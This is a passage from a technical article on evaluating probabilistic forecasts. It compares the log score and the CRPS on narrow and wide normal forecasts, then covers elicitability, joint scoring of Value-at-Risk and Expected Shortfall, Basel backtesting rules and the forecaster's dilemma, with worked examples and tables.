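| CRPS | 0.046 | 0.092 |

The wide forecast has the better log score and the narrow one has the better CRPS.

### Two distances from the truth

The excess expected score is called the score's divergence. It measures how far a forecast p is from the truth f, and every proper score has its own. For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

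∫ f(y) ln(f(y)/p(y)) dy,

which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the true and forecast densities. For the CRPS it is the squared gap between the two cumulative distributions, F for the forecast and G for the truth:

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

When the truth is N(0, 1) and the forecast is N(0, s²), the formulas become

- ln s + 1/(2s²) − 1/2 for the log score;
- (√(2(1 + s²)) − 1 − s)/√π for the CRPS.

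Setting s to 0.5 and 2 gives the numbers in the table.

The wide forecast's excess CRPS is exactly twice the narrow one's because its errors in the probability of falling below a threshold are the same size but extend over twice the distance. Both forecasts misstate this probability by up to 16 percentage points, the narrow one at thresholds of ±0.68 and the wide one at ±1.36. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of two turns the graph of the narrow forecast and the truth into the graph of the truth and the wide forecast.

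Rescaling the outcome variable doesn't change the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, but the divergence does depend on which one is the truth. Outcomes from the broader distribution often land where the narrower one has almost no density, while the broader one still has plenty of density where outcomes from the narrower one land.

### The cost of a surprise

The next table gives the scores of both forecasts for particular outcomes.

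| Outcome | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 1.61 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 1.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 8.23 | 2.11 | 1.72 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 18.23 | 2.74 | 2.72 | 1.99 |

The narrow forecast has the better log score when the outcome is within 0.86 of zero, which happens 61% of the time. It has the better CRPS when the outcome is within 0.89 of zero, which happens 63% of the time. The two scores therefore rank the forecasts the same way about 98% of the time. Their averages rank the forecasts differently because the two scores measure the margin between the forecasts differently.

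Under the log score, the narrow forecast leads by 1.4 at an outcome of 0 and trails by 15.5 at an outcome of 3. Outcomes more than 2 away from zero occur less than 5% of the time, but they account for 45% of the narrow forecast's excess log score. Under the CRPS, the narrow forecast trails by at most 0.85, however extreme the outcome, so its frequent small leads are enough to put it ahead overall.

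Whether the two scores disagree depends on how wide the wide forecast is. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the narrow forecast's is 0.5, both scores favor a wide forecast with a standard deviation of 1.5. When the wide forecast's standard deviation is between 1.66 and 3.55, likelihood still favors it but the CRPS favors the narrow forecast. Above 3.55, both favor the narrow forecast. So the CRPS favors the narrow forecast when both standard deviations are off by a factor of two, but not when both are off by 0.5.

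### The CRPS as an average of simpler losses

The CRPS grows slowly because it adds up Brier scores over thresholds. Moving the outcome one unit further out changes only the Brier scores at the thresholds it passes, each by at most 1, so the CRPS can't rise by more than one unit.

For the same reason, the CRPS hardly penalizes a forecast that gives a rare event almost no probability. The true chance of an outcome above 3 is about 1 in 740. The narrow forecast puts it at 1 in a billion, so the squared gap between the forecast and true probabilities at that threshold is about 0.000002. The wide forecast puts it at 6.7%, which makes the squared gap more than two thousand times as large.

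We can also write the CRPS as an average over quantile levels, as Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, do:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ QL_α(F⁻¹(α), y) dα,

where QL_α is the quantile loss at level α and F⁻¹(α) is the forecast's quantile at that level. To see why the two forms agree, take the levels whose quantiles lie above the outcome. Each contributes 1 − α for every unit of distance between the outcome and its quantile. At a threshold x above the outcome, the levels that contribute are those above F(x), and together they give

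2 ∫ (1 − α) dα from F(x) to 1 = (1 − F(x))²,

which is the Brier score at x. The levels below the outcome give F(x)² in the same way. The CRPS thus averages over users who each need a different quantile, and those users don't all rank the narrow and wide forecasts in the same order.

### Too wide or too narrow?

The narrow forecast has the better CRPS for distributions of every shape, not just normal ones. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves this for any pair of forecasts in which one stretches the true distribution by some factor and the other compresses it by the same factor. The proof uses the stretching argument above.

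The quadratic score, whose divergence is the squared gap between densities, always gives the opposite order. In our example, the narrow forecast's excess is 0.133 and the wide one's is 0.066. The spherical score always ties the two. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* earlier compared the same four scores on normal pairs of this kind, with the same results.

The log score's ranking of the stretched and compressed forecasts depends on the distribution's shape. Buchweitz and colleagues proved that the stretched forecast scores better for normal, exponential, Laplace and gamma distributions, among others, but the compressed one scores better for inverse gamma distributions. The two tie for Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails.

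They also looked for the pattern in real forecasts by comparing ten leading forecasters from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of deaths in each US state. The data ran from April 2020 to March 2023. On average, the four with the widest forecasts ranked 2 places higher on the log score than on the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. One forecaster moved from sixth on the log score to second on the CRPS, and another dropped from fourth to eighth. The Hub's combined forecast came first on both.

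The same tendency appeared among the 50 published entries in a retail sales competition. In both cases the forecasters had supplied only quantiles, so Buchweitz and colleagues had to construct densities to calculate log scores. Those scores therefore depend partly on how the team filled in the tails.

Their test on 30 climate models compares each model with an altered version of itself, rather than with a different forecaster. At each location they matched the mean of a model's summer temperature extremes to that of the observations, then compared the spreads. Where a model's distribution was too wide, they replaced it with one too narrow by the same factor, and the average CRPS divergence improved for all 30 models. Where the distribution was too narrow, they replaced it with one too wide by the same factor, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence improved for all 30.

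These asymmetries also affect which forecast is best when the forecaster is unsure of the spread. Suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, and she can issue only a normal distribution with mean 0. Her best standard deviation is 1.46 under the log score and 1.15 under the CRPS. These values differ only because she is restricted to a normal distribution. If she could issue any density, an equal mixture of the two possible true distributions would be best under both scores.

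### Scoring only the density at the outcome

The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the forecast density at the outcome, while the CRPS depends on the whole forecast distribution. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that the log score is the only smooth, proper, local score, apart from versions that multiply it by a positive constant or add a term that doesn't depend on the forecast.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with a finite number of possible outcomes. Let f_i be the true probability of outcome i, and suppose a forecast that gave it probability p_i scores s(p_i) when it occurs. Properness requires the expected score, Σ f_i s(p_i), to be lowest when the forecast equals the truth. At that point, moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another must leave the expected score unchanged, so

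f_i s′(f_i) = f_j s′(f_j).

With three or more outcomes, this must hold for any two probabilities that add up to less than 1. Then x s′(x) must be the same for every x, so s(x) is a constant minus a multiple of ln x.

*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) notes that the result needs more than two outcomes. With only two, the equation links x only to 1 − x, so other scores, such as the Brier score, also satisfy it. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is s(x) = (1 − x)², where x is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Then x s′(x) = −2x(1 − x), which is the same for x and 1 − x.

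More scores qualify if they can also use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome. Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, describe all the proper scores of this kind, subject to technical conditions. The best known is the Hyvärinen score,

((ln p)′(y))² + 2(ln p)″(y),

which doesn't change if we multiply p by a constant. Statisticians can therefore use it for models whose densities they know only up to a constant factor. It penalizes the narrow forecast much more heavily than the log score does, with an excess of 9, compared with 0.56 for the wide one.

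### The case for likelihood

Papers differ on which score to use. *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Probabilistic Forecasting Framework for Dynamical Systems* (2026) argues that the log score should be the standard for both training and evaluation. In macroeconomics, *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) says the log score is commonly viewed as the broadest measure of density accuracy. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) instead uses the CRPS, because it gives credit for probability placed close to the outcome and is less sensitive to outliers than the log score.

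One argument for the log score is that a forecaster should be judged only on the probability they gave to what happened. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the example of a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One person puts the chances of a Brazilian win, draw and loss at 50%, 30% and 20%, and another puts them at 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The second person gave this result the higher probability and so has the better log score, 0.60 against 0.69. But the Brier score for three outcomes also depends on how each person divided the remaining probability, so it favours the first person, 0.19 against 0.20, which MacKay finds unfair.

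However, users act before they know the result, and their decisions can depend on the whole forecast. Someone deciding whether to insure against a Brazilian defeat would act very differently if the forecast probability of a defeat were 20% rather than zero. Locality is a reasonable principle for judging what a forecaster has claimed about the result, but it doesn't follow from what users stand to lose.

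A second argument is that the log score measures information. With logarithms to base 2, the narrow forecast loses 1.16 bits of information per outcome and the wide one loses 0.46. Differences in log score also stay the same if we restate the forecasts on another scale, because the change multiplies both densities at the outcome by the same factor.

Changing the scale can reverse a ranking by the CRPS. Suppose one forecaster overstates every possible duration of the airport drive, giving 1.25 times the correct value, and another understates it, giving 0.8 times the correct value. By the stretching argument, the second has the better CRPS in minutes. If both forecasts are restated as average speeds, the first forecaster's speeds are 0.8 times the correct values and the second's are 1.25 times, so the first has the better CRPS. This dependence on units is awkward for a general measure of knowledge,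 but it is reasonable for the driver because her loss is proportional to the error in minutes.

The log score also has a direct meaning in betting. In MacKay's example, a coin lands heads with probability p, and a bet on heads at even odds either doubles the stake or loses it. The bettor's money grows fastest in the long run if she bets a fraction 2p − 1 of it on each toss. With p = 0.6 she stakes 20%, and the logarithm of her money grows by an average of 0.020 per toss. This growth rate equals the amount by which her expected log score beats that of a bookmaker who believes the coin is fair.

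If she is overconfident and believes p is 0.8, she stakes 60% and loses 0.085 per toss on average on the same scale, which eventually ruins her. If she is too cautious and believes p is 0.5, she doesn't bet, so she loses nothing but misses the chance to profit.

The log score is therefore the right loss for someone who reinvests everything, has logarithmic utility and can bet on every possible outcome. The driver and the taxi firm aren't in that position. MacKay notes that even gamblers commonly stake only part of the recommended amount, because overestimating their advantage is so costly.

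The last argument comes from model comparison. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare and combine forecasts of UK inflation. The true density is unknown, but the term that depends only on it is the same for both forecasts, so subtracting one divergence from the other leaves the difference in expected log scores. The same idea underlies the Akaike criterion, a standard method for choosing between statistical models.

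That cancellation happens with every proper score. The log score is special because of its connection to Bayesian inference. If someone initially considers two models equally likely, the logarithm of the odds she should later give them equals the accumulated difference in their log scores. After 100 independent days, the difference between the narrow and wide forecasts averages 49 in favor of the wide one, or odds of about 10²¹ to 1. These odds assume that one of the models is true. Here both are false, and a user whose loss is the CRPS would still do better with the narrow forecast.

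### The case for the CRPS

The main argument for the CRPS is that, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, it gives better scores to forecasts with more probability close to the outcome. The log score gives no credit for nearby probability if the density at the outcome itself is low. If rainfall is 21 mm, a forecast concentrated between 18 and 20 mm is more useful to most people than one concentrated between 50 and 60 mm, but the log score may give both very poor scores.

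*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* objects that the CRPS can reward a forecast for putting probability in the wrong place. In a simple version of its example, two forecasts each spread their probability evenly over two intervals. Forecast A covers −1.5 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 1.5, and forecast B covers −0.5 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2.5. If outcomes are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, they always fall in the gap where A has no density. A still has the better average CRPS, 0.417 against 0.583, but its log score is infinite.

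Forecast A scores better because B puts half its probability much further from the outcome. That ranking may be right for someone whose losses are proportional to that distance. But A would badly mislead anyone who needs to know whether the outcome will fall between −0.5 and 0.5.

A second argument for the CRPS is its robustness. Suppose someone mistypes an outcome of 1 as 10 in a record of 400 days. This error adds about 0.46 to the average log score gap between the narrow and wide forecasts, almost as much as the true gap of 0.49. It adds only about 0.002 to the gap in CRPS. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) describes the CRPS as often the more robust choice for estimating a model.

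But an extreme outcome may be real. The log score is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero density, and MacKay defends this penalty by comparing such a forecaster to a gambler who stakes everything and goes bankrupt. Critics answer that forecasters then have to invent tiny probabilities just to avoid the penalty. Which side is right depends on how reliable the data are and whether wrongly calling an outcome impossible would be ruinous for the user.

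The CRPS is also easy to calculate from samples. Weather services often issue an ensemble, which is a set of simulated outcomes rather than a formula for a density. The CRPS then needs only distances, because

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Suppose three simulations of the airport drive give 35, 40 and 48 minutes, and the drive takes 50. The simulated times are an average of 9 minutes from the outcome and 8.67 minutes from each other, so the estimated CRPS is 9 − 4.33 = 4.67 minutes. To calculate a log score, the evaluator would first have to smooth the three values into a density, and the result would depend heavily on how much smoothing she used.

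The CRPS has a drawback when evaluators average it over quantities of different sizes. Suppose Glenn forecasts deaths better in a small state, Bob forecasts them better in a large one, and their errors are the same relative to each state's spread. Buchweitz and colleagues show that Bob then has the better average CRPS, the two tie on the log score, and Glenn has the better quadratic score. Bob should win if every death counts equally, but not if the goal is to learn who forecasts better in a typical state.

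The CRPS also has a uniqueness result. Waghmare and Ziegel consider kernel scores, which are built from distances between outcomes and whose divergence stays the same if the forecast and the truth swap places. When the outcome is a single number, the CRPS is essentially the only kernel score that stays the same when the forecast and the outcome shift by the same amount, and that changes in proportion to the units. Each score is unique in having the properties that its supporters value, so uniqueness can't settle which one to use.

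In practice, the choice of score may often make little difference. Alexander and colleagues cite studies in which scores for a single quantity mostly gave the same rankings. The Covid-19 results partly fit this pattern. Both scores ranked the same forecasters first and last of the ten, but most of the others changed places.

### Reversals within the energy-score family

Even close relatives of the CRPS can disagree. The energy score replaces the distances in its sample formula with powers of distances:

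S_β(F, y) = E|X − y|^β − ½E|X − X′|^β.

Setting β = 1 gives the CRPS. The score is strictly proper for β between 0 and 2, provided the expectations are finite. At β = 2 it becomes the squared error of the forecast mean.

*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) uses this family to show how the choice of score can reorder models. It compares five artificial models of a sine curve. Each puts all its probability on a single value, so its energy score is the absolute error raised to the power β. Model A is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, while Model B is wrong by 2 on one fifteenth of the range and exactly right elsewhere.

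B ranks first of the five and A second at β = 0.2, but at β = 2 A ranks first and B fourth. The definitions of the two models imply that their order switches where 0.1^β = 2^β/15, at β = 0.90. A higher β gives large errors more weight, so B's rare but large error eventually outweighs A's constant small one.

These are effectively point forecasts, but the order can also reverse for spread-out densities. Suppose the truth is again N(0, 1), and we compare the wide forecast, N(0, 2²), with a shifted one, N(0.5, 1), which has the correct spread but the wrong mean.

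| Excess expected energy score | Wide | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
| β = 1 (CRPS) | 0.092 | 0.070 |
| β = 1.5 | 0.107 | 0.135 |
| β = 2 (squared error of the mean) | 0 | 0.25 |

The shifted forecast scores better than the wide one when β is below about 1.3, and worse when β is above that. Waghmare and Ziegel explain this pattern by breaking the difference between two distributions into waves of different lengths, as an engineer does with sound. A higher β gives more weight to the long waves, which describe broad features such as the mean, and less to the short ones, which describe finer details of shape. At β = 2 only the mean matters, so the wide forecast scores as well as the true distribution.

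## How do point forecasts and risk measures rank the same densities?

Many users need only one number from a density forecast. The taxi firm needs the mean journey time, and a bank's risk managers may need only the level that returns have a 1% chance of falling below. For such a user, all densities that give the same number rank equally, however much they differ otherwise.

The narrow and wide forecasts from the last section, N(0, 0.5²) and N(0, 2²), tie for a user who needs the mean, because both have the same mean as the truth, N(0, 1). A forecast that put all its probability on zero would serve her equally well. It doesn't matter to her that the log score ranks the wide forecast higher and the CRPS ranks the narrow one higher.

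### One quantile at a time

Users who need a quantile do care about the spread, but they don't all prefer the same forecast. One example is a bank that needs the Value-at-Risk (VaR), a low quantile of its returns. When the truth is N(0, 1), the expected quantile loss of a reported quantile x at level α is

f(x) + x(Φ(x) − α),

where f is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative form. The narrow forecast leads to a report half as far from zero as the true quantile, and the wide forecast to one twice as far.

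| Expected quantile loss | Truth | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% level | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.378 |
| 5% level | 0.103 | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| 1% level | 0.027 | 0.072 | 0.047 |

The ranking switches at a VaR level of about 4%. The wide forecast's VaR is too low, and under the quantile loss each unit of that error adds α to the loss on almost every day, so the penalty per unit is a fifth as large at the 1% level as at the 5% level. The narrow forecast's VaR is too high. Returns fall below its 5% VaR on 21% of days and below its 1% VaR on 12%. On those days, each unit of shortfall adds nearly the same amount to the loss at both levels, 0.95 at 5% and 0.99 at 1%.

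By symmetry, the narrow forecast has the lower loss at every level between about 4% and 96%, apart from a tie at the median. The CRPS averages the quantile loss over all levels, so it favors the narrow forecast, but the wide one is better for a bank that needs the 1% VaR.

Even at a fixed level, the ranking can depend on the loss. Patton uses a family of losses that are all consistent for the same quantile:

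L(x, y) = (1{y ≤ x} − α)(sgn(x)|x|ᵇ − sgn(y)|y|ᵇ)/b, with b > 0.

Here 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise, sgn(x) is the sign of x, and b = 1 gives the ordinary quantile loss. A lower b gives more weight to errors near zero, where the narrow forecast's errors occur. At the 5% level with b = 0.5, expected loss exceeds that of the true density by 0.052 for the narrow forecast and 0.038 for the wide one, so the wide forecast ranks above the narrow one, the reverse of their order in the table.

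Patton used this family in a simulation of daily stock returns in which the mean return depends slightly on the previous day's return and volatility changes over time. One forecaster knows each day's mean but treats volatility as constant, and the other knows each day's volatility but treats the mean as constant. At the 5% level, the forecaster who knows volatility had the lower average loss for every value of b. At the 25% level, the forecaster who knows the mean did better when b was below about 1, and the one who knows volatility did better when b was higher.

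Volatility matters more in the tail because a change in it moves the 5% quantile more than twice as far as the 25% quantile, while a change in the mean moves both equally. Patton's equations imply that, under the ordinary quantile loss, not knowing the volatility raises expected loss about 14 times as much as not knowing the mean at the 5% level, but only a little over twice as much at the 25% level. The expected gap at the 25% level is about 0.0005, with a standard error of about 0.0004 over his 10,000 simulated days. The result at the 5% level is therefore clear, but the switch at the 25% level may be due to chance.

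### Which numbers can be scored on their own?

A functional T is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function S. In symbols, for every distribution F in the class under study and every x different from T(F),

E_F[S(T(F), Y)] < E_F[S(x, Y)].

Means and quantiles are elicitable under mild conditions. If a functional is not elicitable, no score based on forecasts of that functional alone is guaranteed to rank the correct forecast first, even with unlimited data.

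Kent Osband found a necessary condition in 1985. If the functional has the same value t under two distributions, it must also have the value t under every mixture of them. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under the two distributions, and t minimises both, so it also minimises their average.

Variance fails this test. A distribution with all its probability on −1 has zero variance, and so does one with all its probability on 1. A strictly consistent scoring function would make zero the best report for each, and therefore for an equal mixture of the two, but that mixture has variance 1. Smooth densities lead to the same contradiction, since N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) both have variance 1 but their equal mixture has variance 2.

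The problem disappears if the forecaster also reports the mean. A report of mean m and variance v can receive the score

(y − m)² + (y² − v − m²)².

The mean of Y and the mean of Y² are both elicitable, and together they determine the variance. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) gives these two moments as a simple example of joint elicitability.

Scoring the pair still doesn't produce a single ranking. If the mean is known to be zero, the variance is the mean of Y², so any scoring function for a mean can score a variance forecast. Squared error ranks the narrow forecast first, with an excess loss of 0.56 compared with 9 for the wide one. Volatility researchers also use a loss called QLIKE, which depends on the ratio of the squared return to the forecast variance. It ranks the wide forecast first, with an excess loss of 0.64 compared with 1.61 for the narrow one.

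### Why Expected Shortfall needs a partner

VaR is the threshold where the tail begins, and it does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average outcome in that tail, so at the 2.5% level it is the average of the worst 2.5% of returns.

ES is not elicitable either. Suppose one investment is certain to lose 2, and another loses 4 with probability 1.25% and otherwise nothing. Both have an ES of −2 at the 2.5% level, because half of the second investment's worst 2.5% is a loss of 4 and the other half is no loss. In an equal mixture, the worst 2.5% consists of a loss of 4 with probability 0.625% and a loss of 2 with probability 1.875%. The mixture's ES is therefore −2.5, not −2.

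The first investment's tail begins at −2 and the second's at zero, so the mixture's tail doesn't contain the same outcomes in the same proportions as the two original tails combined. If two continuous distributions have the same VaR and ES, their tails begin at the same point, so mixing them leaves both measures unchanged.

Many risk managers still prefer ES because it is coherent, which means, among other things, that a portfolio's risk never exceeds the sum of its parts' risks. VaR can break this rule. Suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 0.7%. Each has a 1% VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one loses 100 is about 1.4%, so their combined 1% VaR is −100.

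*Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (Fissler, Hlavinová and Rudloff, 2019) notes that expectiles are essentially the only risk measures that are both coherent and elicitable. An expectile is the number that minimises expected squared error when errors on one side count more than errors on the other. Ehm and colleagues show that expectiles are the right decision thresholds for an investor who pays different tax rates on profits and losses. Banks use expectiles much less than VaR or ES.

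### Scoring VaR and Expected Shortfall together

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and ES are jointly elicitable under mild conditions. This disproved a conjecture that quantities are jointly elicitable only when they can be converted into quantities that are each elicitable on their own, as the mean and variance can.

We can build a joint score from the quantile loss. Let v be the reported VaR and e the reported ES, both as returns, so that losses are negative. Define

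Z(v, y) = v − (v − y)/α if y < v, and Z(v, y) = v otherwise.

The expected value of Z equals the mean outcome minus 1/α times the expected quantile loss of v. It is therefore highest when v is the true VaR, where it equals the true ES. In the running example at the 5% level, the true density has a mean of 0 and an expected quantile loss of 0.103, so its ES is −0.103/0.05 = −2.06.

Now take any increasing, strictly convex function C and use the score

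S(v, e, y) = −C(e) − C′(e)(Z(v, y) − e).

Because C′ is positive, the best v for any e is the one that maximizes the average of Z, which is the true VaR. With that v, the expected score is minus the value of the tangent to C at e, evaluated at the true ES. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so the expected score is lowest when e is the true ES.

Any such C gives a consistent score for the pair, and we can also add any scoring function that is consistent for VaR alone. Fissler and Ziegel showed that, under regularity conditions, these are all the consistent scores for the pair. The family is large enough that the ranking of wrong forecasts can change from one score to another. The table uses C(e) = −ln(−e), which gives the score ln(−e) + Z/e − 1.

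| 5% level | VaR | ES | Quantile loss | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | −1.64 | −2.06 | 0.103 | 0.72 |
| Narrow | −0.82 | −1.03 | 0.157 | 2.07 |
| Wide | −3.29 | −4.13 | 0.165 | 1.22 |

With returns in thousands of dollars, the wide forecast is better by 0.85 on the joint score, and the narrow forecast is better by 0.008 on the quantile loss. If an evaluator adds the two scores, the wide forecast ranks first. If she then restates the returns in dollars, the gap in quantile loss grows to 8 while the gap in the joint score stays the same, so the narrow forecast ranks first. Both versions of the sum are consistent for VaR and ES.

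In *Elicitability and backtesting*, Nolde and Ziegel (2016) recommend avoiding this dependence on units by using scores whose differences are all multiplied by the same factor when the units change. Many scores meet this condition. Nolde and Ziegel tried two, the logarithmic score above and one based on square roots, in a simulation with ten forecasting methods and 5,000 days. One method used the true process, and the others estimated their models from the latest 500 days.

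For ES at the level that banks use, the two scores agreed closely. Both ranked the true process first and a fully normal model last, and the only differences were that third swapped with fourth and fifth with sixth. The scores disagreed much more for an extreme expectile. A model with symmetric, fat-tailed shocks came third under a version of squared error and ninth under a logarithmic score, although both scores are consistent for that expectile. Nolde and Ziegel attribute such discrepancies to wrong models and estimation error, in line with Patton's conditions, and warn that average scores can also converge slowly.

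### Murphy diagrams for Expected Shortfall

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose C can check every choice with a Murphy diagram. *Murphy Diagrams* breaks the joint scores into elementary scores and shows that those for ES describe someone who sells put options. A put option pays its buyer the amount by which the outcome falls short of an agreed level, the strike. Suppose the seller receives a premium of α(v − θ) for an option with strike v, where θ is a fixed threshold. Her best strike is the VaR, which gives her an expected profit of α(ES − θ), so she should sell exactly when ES is above θ.

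The diagram plots this seller's average loss against θ. It leaves out the scores that depend only on VaR, because it is meant to compare ES forecasts. VaR still affects the result through the strike.

The study applied the diagrams to daily returns on the US S&P 500 and German DAX stock indices from January 2006 to January 2016. It compared three methods at the 2.5% level. The HEAVY model estimates volatility from price movements within the day, and the GARCH model uses only daily returns. Historical simulation takes the VaR and ES of the latest 1,500 daily returns. The table shows how often returns fell below each method's VaR, which should happen on 2.5% of days.

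| | S&P 500 | DAX |
|---|---|---|
| HEAVY | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| GARCH | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Historical simulation | 2.9% | 2.5% |

Historical simulation comes closest to the target frequency in both markets, but it ranks far behind in the diagrams. HEAVY has the lowest loss at the vast majority of thresholds, with GARCH slightly worse. As with the VaR forecasts that Dimitriadis and Puke studied, the method whose long-run frequency is closest to the target reacts too slowly to market changes.

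The study also tested whether one method dominates another, correcting for the many thresholds involved. The tests did not reject dominance by HEAVY over either rival in either market, though this doesn't prove that HEAVY dominates. They rejected dominance by historical simulation over HEAVY in both markets, and dominance by GARCH over HEAVY for the S&P 500 but not for the DAX (p = 0.17). The evidence for HEAVY is therefore strong against historical simulation and weaker against GARCH.

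### What bank regulators test

Bank regulators use ES to set capital requirements but VaR to test the models. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since January 2023, requires banks that use their own models to calculate ES daily at the 97.5% level, which covers the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The calculation starts from a ten-day horizon and must reflect a period of financial stress. For a standard normal distribution, the 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations below zero, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33.

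The companion chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* uses the one-day VaR at the 99% level for backtesting, which compares a model's past forecasts with what happened. Supervisors count exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeds the VaR, over 250 trading days. The count determines a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
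| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. Individual trading desks face a separate test. A desk must switch to a standard formula if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level within a year.

According to the BIS, which hosts the Basel Committee, large banks change their portfolios so much over several days that comparing a longer-horizon risk measure with actual results would probably not be meaningful. This explains the one-day horizon but not the choice of VaR over ES.

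Counting exceptions does not directly check the size of losses beyond the VaR. Suppose a bank assumes normal returns, but the true distribution is a Student t with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails. If the bank still gets the 99% VaR exactly right, it will have the correct number of exceptions on average, but its 97.5% ES will be about 9% too small.

The count is also an imprecise test of VaR itself. In a given year, a correct model has an 11% chance of falling outside the green zone, and a model whose VaR is exceeded twice as often as it should be has a 44% chance of staying inside it.

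### Pass or fail, or better than a rival?

A model fails the Basel test when there is enough evidence that it understates risk. The narrow forecast fails badly, with about 31 exceptions a year. The wide forecast passes, because it would have an exception about once in 2,400 years, but its ES is twice the true value, so the bank would hold far too much capital. Nolde and Ziegel note that this isn't a problem for the regulator, since banks should always be free to hold more than the minimum. The excess is still a problem for the bank, and a test that passes such a forecast is a poor guide to accuracy.

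In Nolde and Ziegel's simulation, one method wrongly assumed normal shocks when estimating volatility, yet losses exceeded its 99% VaR forecast on 1.0% of days, the correct rate. The method passed all four VaR calibration tests, but four of the other nine methods had a lower average quantile loss. Nolde and Ziegel add that passing such a test is weak evidence that a model is correct, because a test with little power rarely rejects any model. A bank that tunes its model to pass may also end up with worse forecasts.

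They therefore favor adding a comparative backtest, which Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting had proposed. The regulator picks a standard model and a consistent score, then compares the average scores of the bank's model and the standard one. The bank's model passes if it is significantly better and fails if significantly worse. If the difference isn't significant, the bank's model needs further investigation. Here the bank has to show that its model is better, whereas under the Basel test the regulator has to find evidence against it.

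If the standard model were the true N(0, 1), the wide forecast would fail this comparison. Its quantile loss at the 1% level would be 0.020 higher per day, a difference that is usually statistically significant within a year.

Regulators can backtest ES with pass-or-fail tests, despite the common objection that it isn't elicitable. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) credits Acerbi and Szekely with the point that comparing two models requires elicitability, while testing whether a model is correct doesn't. ES is still awkward to validate, because validation needs a function of the report and the outcome that averages to zero only when the report is correct. Fissler and colleagues point out that VaR has such a function and ES on its own does not, so a test of ES also has to involve VaR or some other feature of the distribution.

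Comparative tests also have weaknesses. A bank's model can beat a poor standard model and still be poor. The result can depend on the score, as the simulation with expectiles showed. Distinguishing between similar models takes a lot of data. Nolde and Ziegel needed at least 1,000 days for their rankings to become reasonably stable, and found that 250 days, the Basel test period, could greatly distort the results of both kinds of test.

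Comparing forecasting methods can be informative when the record is long. Nolde and Ziegel applied six methods to 10,920 days of NASDAQ index returns ending in May 2016. For the 99% VaR, only two methods passed their basic two-sided calibration test. Both estimated the tail with extreme value theory, which fits a separate distribution to the largest losses. Those two also had the best average scores, and both VaR scores they tried ranked all six methods in the same order. But for the expectile, the order depended on the score.

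## How can an evaluation concentrate on extreme outcomes?

Many people who use density forecasts can live with errors about ordinary days but not about floods, crashes or storms. However, comparing forecasts only on the occasions when something extreme happened can rank a badly wrong forecast above a perfect one.

### The forecaster's dilemma

If people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of such judgments. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers praised the economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists won their appeal, and the official's sentence was reduced to two years.

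Lerch and colleagues show the problem in a simulation. Each outcome follows N(μ, 2/3), where the signal μ varies from day to day as N(0, 1/3), so outcomes over all days follow N(0, 1). The perfect forecaster knows μ and issues the correct density. The unconditional forecaster issues N(0, 1) every day. The extremist also knows μ but centers the density at μ + 2.5. The last two columns use only outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5%.

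| Forecaster | CRPS, all days | Log score, all days | CRPS, extreme days | Log score, extreme days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

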